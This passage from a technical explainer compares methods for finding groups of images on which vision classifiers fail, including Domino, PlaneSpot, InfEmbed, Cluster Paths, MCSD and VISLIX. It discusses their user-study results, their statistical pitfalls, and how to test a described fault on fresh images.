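| Source of the groups | Main test | Compared with all photographs | Different search |
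|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 20% | 48% |

In the main test, only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.38). The three ranked in the same order in every version, but the shares changed so much that no single figure reliably measures how often users are right.

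Hypotheses that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Participants marked which of the 20 photographs fitted their description, and the average was about 13 for Domino and PlaneSpot and 9 for random mistakes. But within the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, the number of fitting photographs had almost no correlation with how much worse the model did (0.08) or with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent overall.

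The participants also disagreed about what the pictures in each group had in common. For 75 per cent of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, at least one of the three gave a different description from the others, and for 30 per cent all three descriptions differed. As we saw earlier, people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures.

### Why the worst images mislead

Johnson and colleagues attribute the misleading groups to the way the methods select images with many errors. For example, if a model misses 17 per cent of giraffes whatever the background, it will miss about 68 of 400 giraffes photographed next to trees. A method that looks for similar images with many errors could put 20 of those 68 in one group. The description "giraffes next to trees" would fit every photograph a user saw in the group, and the model would have missed every giraffe, but it is no worse at detecting giraffes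 next to trees than other giraffes.

A milder version of the problem occurs even when we form the groups without using the errors. Suppose we divide 2,000 images at random into 100 groups of 20, and the model gets 20 per cent of all images wrong. There is a 96 per cent chance that at least one group has eight or more errors, twice the average. A developer who looks only at the worst group will therefore nearly always find an apparent fault. Testing a difference between clusters on the data that formed them creates a similar problem. The remedy here is to count the errors on new images that fit the group's description.

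The user study has some limits. It tested each hypothesis on photographs from the same set that the algorithms had searched, so the test could include mistakes the participant had already seen. The study also used CLIP, which produced Domino's vectors, to find matching photographs, and this may have favoured Domino. The statistical tests treated the hypotheses as independent observations, although three participants described each group and there were only five kinds of object. The participants were students looking at everyday photographs, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

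The results also leave out about a quarter of the hypotheses, because the researchers could not find 15 photographs that fit each description. Some of these hypotheses may have described real but rare faults.

### Relevance maps

Other methods cluster information about how the model reached its output. A relevance map marks how much each part of an image contributed to that output. SpRAy, from 2019, groups images by clustering these maps. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more recent system, AttributionScanner, which looks for shortcuts by running k-means on representations weighted by this kind of information.

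The earlier example of three heads shows what relevance can add. The layer stored each bird photograph as (10b, s), where b is the background and s is the bird's shape. In a linear head, each coordinate contributes its value times its weight.

| Weights of the head | Contributions | K-means with two clusters splits by |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, s) | Shape |
| (0.1, 1) | (b, s) | Either, equally well |
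| (1, 0) | (10b, 0) | Background |

Unlike the clusters of the original vectors, these clusters follow what the head uses.

Real networks are nonlinear, so a relevance map is an estimate that depends on the method used to compute it. Clustering works better for shortcuts that stay in one place, such as a watermark that is always in the same corner, because their maps are similar. A chest drain can appear in different places, so its maps may have little in common when compared pixel by pixel. A map shows where the model's evidence was, but not what it was. If a zebra's flank is highlighted, the model may have responded to the stripes, the outline or the colour. Researchers can check a suspected shortcut by removing it and seeing whether the output changes, as Kauffmann and colleagues did for logos in CLIP.

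### Influence of the training images

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, require that the model be wrong about all the mistakes in a group for the same reason, and look for that reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses an estimate of how much the loss on a test image z would change if the network had trained without the training image z′:

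I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on image z changes with each of the network's weights, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The program approximates H and gives each image a vector of 100 numbers, called an influence embedding. The dot product of two images' embeddings estimates the influence of one image on the other. K-means then groups the test images by their embeddings, so the training data influences images in the same group in similar ways.

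Wang and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why mistakes stand out. If we consider only the last layer and ignore H, the similarity of two images is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is the penultimate-layer vector, p lists the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and all the images have the same x, with a length of 1. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, y − p is (0.1, −0.1). If it gives that class only 0.1, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). Two mistakes of this kind have a similarity of 1.62, a mistake and a correct answer 0.18, and two correct answers 0.02. Correct answers therefore gather near the origin, while mistakes lie nine times as far out, in directions that depend on the image's features and the kind of mistake.

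Influence embeddings reflect what a model uses more closely than plain representations do, but still imperfectly. In the bird example, the head with weights (0, 1) uses only shape. Including H removes the background's tenfold advantage in size, which improves on clustering the raw vectors, but background and shape still count equally in the influence embeddings.

InfEmbed can also list a group's "opponents", the training images that most increase its loss. Wang and colleagues searched 5,000 ImageNet test images for groups of at least 25 on which a standard classifier was at most 40 per cent accurate, and found 25 such groups. One group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. All the opponents they show for this group contain a clock hand, and they suggest that the model confuses clock hands with thin snakes. Removing the opponents and retraining the network would test this explanation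 directly.

In a test with a known shortcut, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one of five age groups, then trained a network to estimate age. The test X-rays had no marks. For each type of mark, the worst group that InfEmbed found consisted of test X-rays from that age group, and about 80 per cent of its opponents were marked training images. But every training image from that age group had the mark, so the result doesn't show whether the method detected the mark or the age group. A table of accuracy by age group would also have shown which patients the model failed on. A better test would mark only half the images in the age group.

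### Paths through the layers

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately on the activations of several layers and number the clusters in each. A new image then gets a path, such as 2→5→1, that lists its nearest cluster in each layer.

In one experiment they trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, with a coloured patch on every picture. Nine times in ten the patch was red for a cat and blue for a dog. The network was right on 96.5 per cent of similar test pictures but only 54 per cent when the patch colours were random, so it had learned to use the patch. Three paths covered nearly all of the 10,000 pictures:

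| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 of 4,578 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 of 4,572 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

In most of these pictures the colour and the animal agree, so only the few exceptions can show which one a path follows. At least 50 cats on the first path had blue patches, and at least 36 dogs on the second had red ones, so the paths followed the colour. The paths alone show only that the network's layers stored the colour. The evidence that the network used it is that accuracy fell when the researchers changed the pictures.

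The same distinction applies to what Kroeger and Bindschaedler call faithfulness. They train a second program to predict the network's output from the path alone, and measure how often it is right. For a network that sorts celebrity photographs into five types of hair, predictions from the path were right 81 per cent of the time with five clusters in the last layer and about 90 per cent with 15. Predictions from the last layer's five clusters alone were right 71 per cent of the time.

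A path can predict the output well without recording anything the network uses. If a bird classifier relies only on shape, but background and shape agree in 95 per cent of the pictures, a path that records only the background will still predict about 95 per cent of the outputs. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their method as a source of correlations that complements causal analysis, and some of their explanations still need that analysis. For example, one path contained mostly pictures of blond women against warm-coloured backgrounds, along with some of brown-haired women misclassified as blond. Kroeger and Bindschaedler think the background colour and gender probably caused these mistakes. Recolouring the backgrounds would show whether the colour contributed.

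Paths may also help to detect changes in a model's inputs. When the researchers added moderate noise to the celebrity photographs, 10 per cent of the cluster assignments changed while accuracy was still 93 per cent. Small shifts and rotations changed more of the assignments, often with only a modest loss of accuracy. Changes in the assignments could serve as an early warning, but they also mean that two nearly identical photographs can get different explanations for the same answer.

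### Compact groups and object detectors

Two methods from 2025 again combine errors with vectors from another network. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure how closely a group holds together by counting links between neighbours. They connect each image to its k nearest neighbours in CLIP's latent space. The manifold compactness of a group is the average number of links from an image in the group to others in the same group. Their algorithm, MCSD, then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

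Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the audited model's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a fixed share of the number of images, and λ sets how much compactness counts. For example, four scattered images with a loss of 3 each score 12. Four images with a loss of 2 each, which are all neighbours of one another, score 8 + 12λ. The algorithm prefers the second group if λ is more than a third.

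Wang et al. and Yu et al. each compared their methods with Domino on photographs from Domino's benchmark. The table gives the share of a group's ten most typical images that had the known fault.

| Kind of fault | Domino (Wang and colleagues) | InfEmbed | Domino (Yu and colleagues) | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare images | 40% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| Correlation | 45% | 55% | 36% | 47% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 52% | 61% |

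Both new methods beat Domino, but the two papers' figures for Domino differ by 8 to 13 points, so we can't tell from the table which new method is better. Rankings also depend on the benchmark. PlaneSpot found more faults than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' photographs but did much worse in Yu and colleagues' tests. On Plumb and colleagues' drawings, InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the faults and PlaneSpot 85 per cent in a partial repeat of the benchmark, but InfEmbed had more false alarms (15 against 7 per cent).

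Yu and colleagues also judge the groups by compactness, which favours an algorithm designed to maximise it. A group is compact when CLIP places its images close together, and the user study gives little reason to expect that a coherent group correctly diagnoses the model's fault.

The examples are still plausible. Among celebrities with blond hair, MCSD found a group of men for whom a hair classifier was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for all blond people. In driving footage, it found a group of night scenes where a pedestrian detector's average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, was 54 per cent instead of 71. But the algorithm selected these images partly for their high loss, so the figures probably exaggerate how badly the models do on blond men or at night in general.

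VISLIX is a system for auditing object detectors, which can make several different mistakes in one picture. For each detection, it cuts out the object and a surrounding region twice as large, and computes vectors for both with BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text. The wider region can help explain a mistake. In one example, a detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider region showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX reduces the vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP and clusters only the mistakes with a density-based algorithm.

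To estimate how often the detector is right on similar objects, Yan and colleagues then add a correct detection to a group if it lies closer to one of the group's mistakes than those mistakes typically lie to their own nearest neighbours. If the mistakes are nearly identical, for example because they come from successive frames of a video, the allowed distance is tiny and the system may leave out most of the correct detections. The detector's accuracy on these objects will then look lower than it is.

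VISLIX also writes an explanation for each group. One language model generates questions about the image, a vision-language model answers them, and the first model summarises the conversation. The explanations may suggest useful ideas, but they are guesses about why the detector failed, because neither model has access to its internals.

### Stating the group first

Instead of looking for a group and then naming it, a developer can begin with a description and collect the images that match it. VISLIX allows users to define groups in words. Johnson and colleagues' method for testing hypotheses can serve the same purpose, and the procedure is simple:

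1. Write a description so clear that two people would sort the same photographs in the same way.
2. Collect every matching image, or a random sample of them, without looking at the model's answers.
3. Compare the error rate with that on the remaining images.

This avoids selecting images for their errors. It can also find faults involving attributes that are too rare or too weakly stored to form clusters.

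The second step is the difficult one because, although CLIP can quickly find photographs that match a description, the best matches may not be typical. In the user study, the model recognised 88 per cent of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but only 58 per cent of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues also compared two search methods using five descriptions. Even after they removed every photograph that didn't fit its description, the model was right on 47 per cent of the photographs from one method and 30 per cent of those from the other.

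A random sample avoids this bias but takes more work. Suppose the engineer's detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians at dusk and 10 per cent at other times. With 200 photographs from each group, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so she would probably detect it. But if only one photograph in 20 was taken at dusk, she would have to look through about 4,000 to find 200.

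She also has to think of checking dusk, and clustering can help. She could cluster half of her photographs, write down what the groups with the most mistakes seem to have in common, and then test these descriptions on the other half. Even if the detector fails at dusk, she won't know whether it uses the light level. Its training data may have included too few dusk scenes, or people may wear darker clothes in the season when most of the dusk photographs were taken. Darkening her daytime photographs and rerunning the detector would show whether the light level itself affects the score.
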